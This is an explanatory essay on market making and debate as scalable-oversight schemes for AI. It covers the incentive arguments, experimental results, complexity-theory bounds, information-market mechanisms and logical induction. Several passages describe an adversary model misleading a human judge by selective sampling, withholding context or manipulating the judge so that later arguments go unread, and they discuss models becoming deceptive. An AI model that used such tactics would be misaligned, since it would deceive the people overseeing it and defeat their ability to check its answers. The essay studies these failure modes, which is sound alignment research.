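Hubinger's reply holds in the middle row. If M expects silence half of the time, showing a coin earns more than silence, so an Adv that takes M as given would show a coin in every round. M would then learn to expect a coin every time and would open at the true answer of 7. At that point, showing a coin would earn nothing, while one silent round would leave H a coin short and move M by 0.2, so the same Adv, still looking only at its present reward, would fall silent. Showing a coin and staying silent earn the same reward only when Adv shows a coin in about five rounds out of seven, and M then opens at 6.4. In this case, causal myopia does not make the truth an equilibrium.

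Spare rounds change the result. With twenty rounds for ten coins, H loses nothing from one silent round, so M can stay at 7. But Adv then earns zero whether or not it shows a coin, so its reward gives it no incentive to keep showing them. The market can therefore stay at the true answer, but the incentives don't ensure that it does.

Neither side has proved a general claim. Shah said the standard results about games don't apply, because Adv optimizes only for the present step while its arguments change the situation it will face next. He expected that one could prove convergence for debate, where two players compete for a fixed prize, and guessed that market making would fail to converge on the coin problem even with unlimited data and perfectly flexible models. Hubinger agreed that a training method that doesn't reward planning is only a start. He would add oversight to push Adv towards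 the right kind of myopia, but said nobody knew whether this would work. Shah mentioned that he might test the coin problem in code, which would be an easy way to settle at least this example.

A toy experiment with a different design shows that rewarding surprise doesn't by itself reward truth. In the blog post *The Greedy Doctor Problem*, a simple learning agent plays a doctor who sees whether a patient is healthy, which a coin flip decides, and then announces a diagnosis. A second model tries to predict the next diagnosis from the previous ten, and the doctor does best when it can't. The doctor had no random-number generator, so it learned to tie its diagnoses to the patient's condition, its only source of unpredictability. But half of the trained doctors reported the opposite of what they saw and got the same reward. The post adds that a doctor who could generate random numbers would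 do equally well by ignoring the patient. Market making has one advantage over this design, because Adv has to change a forecast of H's opinion, and H can evaluate what Adv says. Any check on whether Adv's surprises are true therefore has to come from H.

### A steady prediction can still be false

Shah gave an example of an argument that could mislead a careful H. The question is what 100 numbers add up to, and the true sum is about 1,000. Adv says that it picked two of the numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and so the sum is probably about 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest numbers. Adv profits if the argument moves H even slightly towards 2,500.

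Hubinger replied that another argument could correct the error, for instance by reminding H of a more reliable way to add the numbers. M would learn that the correction follows, and the trick would stop changing its prediction. He also hoped that cross-examination, which lets Adv question the earlier copy of itself that made the claim, would expose the false sampling. Shah accepted this only when the trick, the correction and everything else H needs fit into the run. If Adv always has another argument that would make H abandon the current answer, even a true one, no single answer is stable. M's best response is then to spread its prediction over the answers H might give, so a user who samples from that prediction gets the truth only some of the time.

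Hubinger accepts a deeper version of this objection, which also applies to debate. Some false arguments may convince people more than any true ones, even after they have heard every counterargument. He thinks market making would probably handle this better than debate, but doesn't hold this view strongly. Better training can't solve the problem, because M would already be predicting H's belief correctly. How often it arises depends on the judge and the subject, since a judge can reliably reject a bad argument about arithmetic but may not be able to do so on a political question.

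As one commenter pointed out, Adv's opening message could manipulate H into giving an extreme answer and ignoring everything that follows. If the message takes H from 0.5 to 0.99 and H stops reading, M learns to predict 0.99 as soon as it sees the message, and its loss falls to 0.06, the lowest possible value for that answer. Nothing Adv writes afterwards can change H's answer, so M's prediction stays at 0.99. Another commenter gave a cruder example, in which a message makes H run out of the room. Cross-examination does not help in either case, because it adds a later argument that H will not read. Debate has the same problem, as the first commenter acknowledged.

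### Questions that take longer than training

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, asked what M would do with a question that takes H far longer to settle than any question in training. He imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People still haven't settled that question after centuries of argument, partly because they don't fully understand why voting is rational or what stops harmful ideas from spreading under free speech.

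The answer depends on the stopping rule. If every training run ends after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what H thinks at that point. On the 1690 question, that would mostly reflect H's background and temperament. A fixed limit would do less harm if H stayed uncertain until the arguments ran out, but Dai doubted that most people could manage this. Hubinger said he had a different rule in mind, under which a run ends when M's predictions settle. Dai's version of that rule discards questions that take too long to settle, so M never trains on the kind of question that worries him.

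Dai then described two models that no training loss could separate. One predicts H's belief when it finally settles, and the other predicts H's belief after a fixed number of rounds, longer than any training question needed. They give the same answer to every question that settles in time, but they may disagree completely on the 1690 question. Hubinger said he would call the second model a failure of inner alignment, meaning that training produced a model with a different objective from the one its loss describes, though he admitted that the distinction is murky here.

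He guessed that simply scaling up current methods would in practice produce a deceptive model. If the model were not deceptive, he expected it to follow some odd substitute for H's settled opinion. If it did try to report H's opinion after some number of rounds, he thought the simplest model would have no fixed cutoff and might average over runs of different lengths, with longer runs exponentially less likely. Suppose H would stay at 0.9 for the first twenty rounds and at 0.2 after that. If such a model assumed an average run of ten rounds, the user would see only its answer of 0.81, although H's settled opinion is 0.2.

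Dai's practical concern was decisions with deadlines, such as whether to join a system of government run by AI, or how to respond when a hostile superintelligence demands most of a group's resources. Hubinger said he would prefer to avoid irreversible decisions until people understand these systems better, though he conceded that this might not be possible. Waiting helps with the choice about government only if nobody forces a quick decision, and it doesn't help against extortion, where the other side sets the deadline. Hubinger also said he had meant the proposal as a training target that might be good if a model reached it, and never as a solution to the problem of how models generalise.

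### What the experiments measured

Holmes's 2024 demonstration was a project for an AI alignment course, which awarded it a prize for work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Holmes described it as a toy demonstration that fell short of testing whether the proposal works.

In November 2025, Gho and colleagues reported far more data. They ran the prompt-only cycles described earlier with five GPT models, seven Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They used five sets of questions, each reduced to a choice between two answers. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge, and two parts of the ETHICS benchmark test moral common sense and fairness.

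The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from M's first judgement to its last. It includes each family's average and some of the larger models.

| | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT family average | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 1.64 | −1.18 | 1.71 | −0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.51 | −3.26 | −0.51 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
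| Qwen3 family average | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.70 | 13.01 | 6.22 | 6.91 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 family average | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.96 | 4.32 | 1.22 | −1.36 | −1.61 |

Fourteen of the fifteen family averages in the paper match the results for the individual models. The exception is the GPT average on the justice questions, which the paper gives as −1.00. The results for the five GPT models average −0.31, and the average is −1.00 only if one omits GPT-4.1-nano, the only GPT model that improved on those questions. The error makes the method look slightly worse than it did in the experiment, but both averages are negative.

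Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, but the gains were uneven. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 14 points on average. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models, gained 5.9, while the other four GPT models averaged 0.1. More than half of the Llama models' total gain came from the 70-billion-parameter model's improvement on TruthfulQA. Both gpt-oss models became less accurate on four of the five question sets. Some differences are also small. TruthfulQA has roughly 800 questions, so gpt-oss-120b's 0.51-point gain amounts to about four answers.

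Gho and colleagues attribute the pattern to model size. They say very small models can't reason well enough to benefit from the exchange, and very large ones already answer so many questions correctly that they have little room to improve. The results only partly support this. Qwen3 235B, the largest model in its family, gained 6.5 points on average, and gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model, did worse than any other. Having little room to improve can also explain why a strong model gains little, but not why it gets worse.

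The trader's instructions suggest one possible reason. In a sample prompt that the paper reproduces, M has already judged, with complete certainty, that it is morally acceptable to wash dishes with dishwashing liquid. The trader must write one sentence that moves the prediction as far as possible, which can only be towards the wrong answer. A trained M would have learned to ignore such sentences, but an untrained M might be swayed, and the more often its first answer is right, the more often the trader is pushing it towards an error. Gho and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Qwen3 235B's gains are evidence against it unless that model is unusually hard to sway.

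It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the trader. The experiment had no condition in which M reconsidered its answer without hearing an argument. Models can correct some mistakes by thinking again, and Gho and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3's training may be one reason for that family's large gains. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but they print no table of debate results, and their conclusion notes that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations.

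The experiments did not test most of the objections. The trader had instructions not to make up information, so the runs did not test how M copes with deliberate falsehoods, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine dishonest participants. No person judged the arguments, so nobody could be misled, stop reading or need more time. Since the trader was a copy of M, it knew nothing that M didn't and probably shared many of its mistakes. Neither role learned from its rewards, so the trader had no chance to discover that holding back facts or choosing arguments at random would earn it more. These results therefore can't settle the disagreement between Shah and Hubinger over where training would lead.

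## Can market making help a judge who could not check the answer alone?

The experiments used short questions, most of which a person could answer without help. Hubinger designed market making for questions that H could not answer alone, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether it would work as he intends. To study that, theorists model H as a computer program with limited time, assume that the AI models play perfectly, and ask how hard a question can be before H has no strategy that produces the right answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced this method when they proposed debate. Rohin Shah used it to argue that market making is weaker than debate, and Hubinger used it to argue the opposite.

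### Adding up a long list

In Shah's example, H must learn the sum of N numbers but can add only two numbers at a time.

Debate settles this quickly. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the numbers 12, 5, 8, 3, 7, 9, 4 and 6 add up to 58, when they add up to 54. The debater must say how the 58 divides between the two halves of the list, and at least one of the two figures must be false. It gives 28 for the first four numbers, which is right, and 30 for the last four, which add up to 26. The opponent can see the whole list and disputes the 30. The debater then divides 30 into 16 for "7 and 9" and 14 for "4 and 6", and the opponent disputes the 14. The debater divides 14 into 4 and 10. H looks at the last number on the list, sees that it is 6 and not 10, and knows that the debater lied.

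H has checked three divisions and one number. Each division halves the part in dispute, so the length of the debate grows with log N. A list of 1,024 numbers takes ten divisions, and a list of a million takes about twenty.

Shah argued that market making can't use this shortcut. H can verify only the sum of two numbers and has no reason to trust Adv's claim about half of the list. Adv therefore has to take H through every addition, seven for eight numbers and 1,023 for 1,024, so the run grows with N. Shah saw this as a general difference between the methods, since H only has to recognise the better of two arguments in a debate but has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves in market making. He concluded that debate would produce the more capable model with transcripts of equal length, and that market making could catch up only with much longer and more expensive training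 runs.

He described the gap using complexity classes, which group problems by how the resources a computer needs grow with the length of the question. P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually let H solve anything in P and nothing harder. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check. For example, filling in a giant sudoku may be very hard, but checking a finished grid is easy. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, where the answer depends on every possible reply to every possible move.

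Shah placed market making at NP, because Adv can supply a proof and H can check it. Debate reaches PSPACE because it is a game in which H has to follow only the one line of play that the debaters choose. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this. Debate's advantage also depends on perfect play. Without it, debate covers only what H can verify directly, which is NP again.

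Later work supports Shah's estimate for debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to read to decide it correctly. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, $\log s + 3$ bits are enough, so 23 bits settle a question that takes a million gates. They also proved that the number of bits must grow at least as fast as $\log n$ for any question whose answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, as a sum does. These results concern what debate can do in principle. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, still lists better debate protocols among its open problems, along with the question of when such schemes have desirable equilibria.

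### Letting Adv quote M

Hubinger replied to Shah that Adv can quote M. Adv can ask M any question, including what half of the list adds up to. If H accepts M's predictions as evidence, one argument is enough for a list of any length.

H decides beforehand to listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of this list is $z$, because M's most likely answer for the first half is $x$, its most likely answer for the second half is $y$, and $x + y = z$.

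Hubinger then shows by induction that M can't settle on a wrong sum. The proof starts with the smallest case and then shows that each larger case follows from the smaller ones.

1. Start with a list of one number. H can look at the number, so the only argument H will accept is the true one. If M predicted anything else, Adv could earn a reward by making that argument. M therefore has to give the right answer from the start if Adv is to have no profitable argument left.
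2. Now take a list of $n$ numbers and suppose that M is right about every shorter list. Both halves are shorter, so $x$ and $y$ are correct.
3. H can add $x$ and $y$, and will reject any argument that gets this addition wrong. The only argument that H will accept therefore leads to the true sum.
4. If M predicted another sum, Adv could again earn a reward by correcting it. At equilibrium, M gives the true sum immediately.

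For the eight numbers above, Adv quotes M's 28 and 26, and H adds them to get 54. H learns the answer from one addition, while debate needed three divisions.

M's answer of 28 is trustworthy only if M is right about 12 + 5 and 8 + 3, and those answers depend on M reading the four numbers correctly. For a list of 1,024 numbers, the proof relies on M being right about 2,046 shorter lists. Market making moves the other additions out of the run and into training, where M may learn to add in general without training on every list.

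### From sums to every decidable problem

The argument also works beyond addition. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies it to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules, and H can check any single step. Adv argues that one step takes the machine from its present position to a certain new one, and that M predicts the answer "yes" from there. The induction is on the number of steps left before the machine stops. With one step left, H sees the answer directly. With more steps left, the new position is one step closer to the end, so M is already right about it.

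The tape may be too long for H to read, so Hubinger lets Adv and M use pointers, short references that can stand for any amount of text. H can then handle the tape without copying it. With pointers, the proof covers all decidable problems (the class R), which are those that some program is guaranteed to answer correctly in finite time.

Without pointers, Adv must quote M's outputs about small facts, such as which symbol was at a given place after a given number of steps. H needs to read only the numbers that identify the place and the step. Even a step number as large as $2^{100}$ has only about 100 binary digits, so this version of the proof covers problems that take exponential time. The table follows the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a later post about rival schemes. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

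| Class | Problems that a program can solve | Scheme that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | in polynomial time | Copying H's own answers |
| PSPACE | with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | in exponential time | Market making without pointers |
| NEXP | in exponential time, if it could always guess correctly | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | in some finite time | Market making with pointers |

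In Hubinger's definition, a scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. H trusts the answer because a model that gave a different one would not be optimal, so H doesn't have to be able to confirm it. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme might be stronger than the table suggests. Hubinger was reasonably confident in the proofs but pointed out that he isn't a complexity theorist.

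A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal models in these schemes, which do solve such problems. The safety arguments are about optimal models, so they wouldn't establish that any real model is safe. Another commenter replied that the classes were only ever an analogy. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of a question, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small puzzle from a hard class but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is an easy problem in theory. The second commenter's view seems the better way to read the results, which show how far H's trust could extend if training worked perfectly but don't predict what a trained model will be able to do.

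### When claims support each other in a circle

Shah accepted that market making could solve any computable problem if H trusted M and training didn't break down, but he objected that H's trust might itself break the training. Early on, M gives many wrong answers. Adv can quote one of them in support of a false claim, and H, who can't check it, gives feedback as though it were true, so M learns from the error.

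The proof avoids this because every claim rests on smaller claims, down to ones that H can check. Shah gave an example in which that order is missing. Suppose M answers that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8, and H can check that one equation rearranges the other but can't do the arithmetic. (In a realistic case, both equations would be much longer.) Adv can argue for 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting M's addition, and for 2 + 5 = 8 by quoting M's subtraction. Both arguments pass H's check, so H's feedback confirms both errors. The induction can't rule this out because neither claim is simpler than the other.

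Hubinger thought that H could, at least in theory, insist on an order from simple to complex for any computable claim. Shah compared this to the idea that H could in theory write down a perfect reward for an AI system, which is true but doesn't help an actual person. He also thought the problem might not matter, because a true claim usually has many arguments for it and M is unlikely to be wrong about all of them in the same way. For example, if M also believes that 3 + 5 = 8, Adv can use this to argue that 8 − 5 = 3. Both wanted to see experiments.

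Another commenter suggested that a good order could emerge without H enforcing it. A half-trained M is more often right about simple cases, and an H who knows this will find arguments from simpler cases more convincing. Suppose Adv has misled H about a long list by subtracting one of M's wrong answers from another. At the next step, Adv can point out that M's answer for the sum of all but the last number is 143 and that the last number is 12, so the total is 155. H should find this more convincing than the subtraction, and correct answers would spread from short lists to long ones. The commenter conceded that this is much less natural outside computation, and Shah said that was his main point. A question like "was the invasion justified?" has no clear set of simpler cases, so H wouldn't know which of M's answers to trust first.

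Even with a clear order, small errors add up. One commenter noted that if M is right only most of the time, a long chain of claims will probably contain a mistake, and training may then fail to reward the correct answer. For example, if each of the 2,046 answers beneath the sum of 1,024 numbers has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 13%. In practice, the outcome would depend on whether training corrects errors in the short lists faster than they spread to the long ones. The proof doesn't address this because it considers only an M that has already reached equilibrium.

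Shah expected debate to cope better with circular support. A debate shows a whole chain of claims, so an opponent can point out that the last one rests on the first, if the circle is short enough to fit into the debate. In market making, H sees only M's predictions, not what led to them.

An alignment researcher who discussed these results elsewhere doubted that R is the right class for market making, because the proof ignores how little human feedback is available. H must be ready to judge arguments about any intermediate claim, however obscure, but for most questions developers could collect human judgements on only a tiny fraction of those claims.

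### Why a correction may not pay

The complexity results treat H as a program that checks steps, but many questions require a judge to weigh facts that someone else has selected. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh study this situation with an evaluator who reasons perfectly about what she hears but has less information than the model that supplies her facts.

In the fact-checking example, the seller gains by withholding the second fact if the judge pays for information as soon as she has read it. Suppose she is estimating the chance that a small firm fails this year, and her starting estimate is 0.1. The seller knows that the firm's auditor has resigned, and learning this would raise her estimate to 0.4. He also knows that the auditor resigned from all its clients because it was closing down, and learning this as well would bring her estimate down to 0.2.

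The evaluator's payoff follows the logarithmic scoring rule. She values information by comparing her new forecast with her old one, and she judges both by her new belief. For the resignation alone, this gives

$$0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.9} = 0.31.$$

For both facts together, it gives

$$0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.9} = 0.04.$$

The seller earns about seven times as much by leaving out the explanation. (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh print the gains as log 0.4 − log 0.1 and log 0.2 − log 0.1, or 1.39 and 0.69, which hold only if the event occurs. The seller prefers to leave out the second fact on either calculation.)

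The evaluator's move to 0.4 is reasonable. In the example, two thirds of such resignations are for reasons that put the risk of failure at 0.5, and one third are for harmless reasons that put it at 0.2, so the average is 0.4. She could do better by asking why the seller didn't mention the reason. A seller who knew of a damaging reason would have earned 0.51 by revealing it, so silence suggests a harmless one. But she can draw this conclusion only if she knows that the seller knows the reason, and a person questioning an AI system usually doesn't know which relevant facts it has left out.

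### Buying a second opinion

For information that sellers already hold, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the recursive inspection protocol. It extends an existing idea, in which a buyer sends a language model to read the information on offer and decide whether to buy it. This solves the old problem that a buyer can't judge information without seeing it and has no need to pay once she has. In their protocol, the language model can also buy information about the offer from the market before deciding, and can do the same before buying that information, down to a fixed depth. For example, before buying the news of the resignation, it could pay somebody else for the reason for it.

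The buyer has to keep all the information she buys. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why with a choice between raw legumes, which are toxic, boiled legumes, which are the best meal, and rice, which is merely unhealthy. Suppose she learns that boiling removes the toxins, but uses this fact only to decide which other facts to buy and then discards it. When she chooses her meal, she knows that legumes are toxic but not that boiling makes them safe, so she eats rice.

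A buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer provably expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only information she has paid for. Its developers have built a working server, but they don't report whether the people or programs using it reach better decisions. The protocol suits facts that sellers can look up with little effort, but not AI training, where the model has to do some work to generate each piece of information.

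### Paying for each contribution in hindsight

For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the hindsight payment from their extension of market making, which they call the marginal-value mechanism. Copies of one model contribute in turn, and copy $n$ receives

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(x_n) - U(x_{n-1}) \mid \text{all the information}\,\big] - p_n,$$

where $x_n$ is her choice after its contribution, $x_{n-1}$ is her choice before it, $U$ is her payoff and $p_n$ is the price of the information.

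Suppose one copy reports the resignation and the next explains it. The evaluator's final belief is 0.2, and she uses it to score all three of her forecasts.

| Forecast | Average score if the chance is 0.2 | Reward for the copy that moved her there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, before any information | −0.545 | – |
| 0.4, after the resignation | −0.592 | −0.05 |
| 0.2, after the explanation | −0.500 | +0.09 |

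The misleading half of the story now loses its author money, and the correction earns a profit. If the explanation had lowered the estimate only to 0.25, reporting the resignation alone would still have been profitable, because 0.4 would have been a better forecast than 0.1. The mechanism penalizes a claim only when the claim leaves the evaluator with a worse forecast than saying nothing would have.

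The design works only if another copy can always step in. The two copies together earn 0.04, but the first would earn 0.31 if the second kept quiet, so the pair would gain by agreeing that the second stays silent. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of copies, so that a newcomer can always earn 0.09 by breaking such an agreement.

The theorem describes the equilibrium in which each copy makes its best move at every point, given how later copies would respond. A contribution is inextensible if no later copy can add to it and still profit after further copies make their best replies. At equilibrium, the first copy makes the inextensible contribution that the evaluator values most highly when she has heard nothing else, and the other copies stay silent.

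In the example, the resignation alone is not inextensible, because a later copy could add the explanation. If the two facts are free and nothing else bears on the question, the first copy reveals both together and earns 0.04. The evaluator then has the explanation from the start, so no later copy has to correct the first. Similarly, in market making, M is supposed to give the final answer immediately.

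This equilibrium can still produce errors. The evaluator values the first contribution by what she knows at the time, while the ideal contribution is the one she would value most if she knew everything the model knows. When some information is expensive, the contribution she values most may not be the ideal one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample in which the evaluator chooses between options 0 and 1. Option 1 is better, but she initially believes that option 0 is. Three facts are available: the first shows that option 1 is better, the second seems to refute the first, and the third refutes the second. At each stage, she values the option she believes is right at 1 and the other at 0. The first two facts cost almost nothing, and the third costs 100.

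| Facts revealed | Her choice | Copy 1 earns | Copy 2 earns | Copy 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +1 | – | – |
| First and second | 0 | −1 | +1 | – |
| All three | 1 | +1 | −1 | −99 |

Copy 3 won't spend 100 to earn 1, so copy 2 can safely attack. Copy 1 predicts this and outputs nothing. The evaluator keeps option 0, although one true fact that was easy to present would have led her to the right choice. The same can happen in a public argument when answering a one-sentence objection takes a statistics course.

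The price of the third fact causes the whole failure. At a price of 0.2, copy 3 would earn 0.8 by defending the truth, so copy 2 would keep quiet and copy 1 would reveal the first fact. The same would happen if the right choice were worth 150, because copy 3 would then earn 50 even at a price of 100. In this example, the truth loses only when defending it costs more than the decision is worth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a similar general result, that the evaluator never loses more than some measure of the cost of defending the right information, but they haven't done so yet.

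The evaluator is also an ideal reasoner who shares the model's prior probabilities. She takes into account that the model chose which claims to make, and she knows how much weight to give them. The mechanism therefore protects against missing context, but not against arguments that exploit a mistake in a judge's reasoning. A human judge would repeat the mistake when computing the final rewards, and would reward the copy of the model that had exploited it.

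## What does logical induction require of its prices?

Market making and its extensions depend on a judge's final opinion, so their answers can be no better than that opinion. In mathematics, a proof can settle a claim regardless of anyone's opinion, but a reasoner still has to decide how confident to be before a proof is found. Logical induction is a theory of how to do this. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited money from them.

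### Claims that are settled but not yet worked out

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, but this breaks the rules of probability theory. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, a true mathematical claim follows from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. The claim about the digit must therefore have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone who obeys the rules perfectly must already know every answer that follows from the axioms.

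*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the result of a computation. Suppose a computer is about to print a number. An onlooker may be unsure of the number because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and only evidence about the coin will help her. Or she may know the program and the input but not have had time to work through the program, in which case she can become more certain just by thinking. Bayes' rule describes how to learn from evidence, but not how to learn from thinking.

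The usual defence of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument, which shows that a bookmaker can take a guaranteed profit from anyone whose odds break them. If a person values a contract on rain at 60 cents and a contract on no rain at 60 cents, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20 and pay out only $1. Ruling out every guaranteed profit is too strict for mathematical claims. Suppose she prices a contract on a digit of π being 7 at 10 cents because she hasn't calculated the digit. A bookmaker who has calculated it and found a 7 can buy the contract knowing it will pay $1, and she loses money only because she hasn't done the same calculation. The philosophers Hacking and Eells called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one that requires only that no strategy a computer can work out in reasonable time makes unlimited profits.

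### Proofs, prices and traders

The market needs a source of settled answers. Garrabrant and colleagues use a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences in a formal language. For example, on day $n$ it might list every theorem that follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in a proof of at most $n$ characters. Hard theorems may take an extremely long time to appear.

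Each day, the market also posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. As in a prediction market, a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at the day's price. This price stays fixed all day, whereas under the LMSR it rises as a trader buys. The market maker instead computes the traders' orders before it posts the price.

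A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. The program must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to produce its formula on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the orders.

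If traders' orders didn't have to change continuously with prices, some sentences would have no price that traders couldn't exploit. An example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share pays $1. Otherwise it is false and a share pays nothing. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise would profit at every possible price. A trader with continuous orders can't do this, because if it buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. In effect, such a trader can distinguish prices only to a limited precision.

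Most of the shares that a trader holds will be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so their value is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value the holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world on day $n$ is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the day's list of proved sentences true. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible. The possible values of a trader's holdings, over all days, form the set

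$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\},$$

where $T_i$ records the shares that the trader bought or sold on day $i$ and the cash that changed hands, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ is the total value in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, there is some fixed amount that the trader never stands to lose more than, and no such limit on what it stands to gain.

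Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that could still turn out worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose the Peano axioms can prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove either φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither sentence is ever settled. An ordinary prediction market can't reward this trade, because it pays out only on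 contracts whose outcome somebody declares.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A procedure that produces such a market's prices is a logical inductor. The criterion applies to the whole infinite run, so it doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. A trader could make a large profit that day, but the profit would be finite, and exploiting the market requires unbounded profit.

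### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist, by giving an algorithm that computes the prices. It has three parts.

The first part sets prices against a single trader. Consider a trader that orders $0.7 - p$ shares of one sentence when the price is $p$, which means that it buys below 70 cents and sells above. At 70 cents it orders nothing, so that is a safe price for the market maker to post. Now consider a trader that orders one share at any price. The safe price here is $1, because the trader then pays $1 for something worth at most $1. To find safe prices in general, the proof uses an adjustment rule

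$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} + \text{shares ordered at the old price},$$

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. A set of prices is safe if this rule leaves it unchanged. At such prices, the trader orders nothing, buys only at $1 or sells only at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that safe prices exist. By this theorem, any continuous rule that turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list leaves at least one list unchanged. The trader's orders must therefore change continuously with the prices. A computer may not be able to write down the exact safe prices in full, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, or at most $1 in total.

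This pricing step limits the trader's gain in every possible labelling of the sentences as true or false, including contradictory ones, without using the list of proofs. Information about what is true therefore has to come from the trader whose orders the step balances. The rest of the algorithm builds that trader by combining all efficiently computable traders into one.

Adding up the traders' orders wouldn't work. Suppose one trader buys a share of a false claim at 50 cents every day, and another sells a share of it at 50 cents every day. Their orders cancel, so the combined trader gains nothing and the pricing step can leave the price at 50 cents. But once the refutation appears, the seller's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, at the buyer's expense.

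The second part prevents this by giving each trader a budget of $b$ dollars. The algorithm checks the trader's holdings in every plausible world. If the trader has ever stood to lose the whole budget, it can't trade again. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the day's order until the trader can't lose more than it has left. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is $3 down in its worst plausible world, and its new order could lose another $4 there. It has $2 left, so the algorithm halves the order. In the example of the false claim, the buyer's money soon runs out, and from then on the seller's orders push the price down.

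A trader whose possible losses always stay below its budget trades exactly as it would without one. Any trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough not to change its trades.

The third part merges the traders. There is no general way to tell whether a program will finish in a reasonable time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a time limit. It runs each program up to its limit and counts it as placing no order if it hasn't finished. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The algorithm then gives trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$ and adds up the weighted orders, for every $k$ and every whole-dollar $b$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so the sum never includes more than a finite number of programs. Since each trader can lose at most its budget, the merged trader can lose at most

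$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

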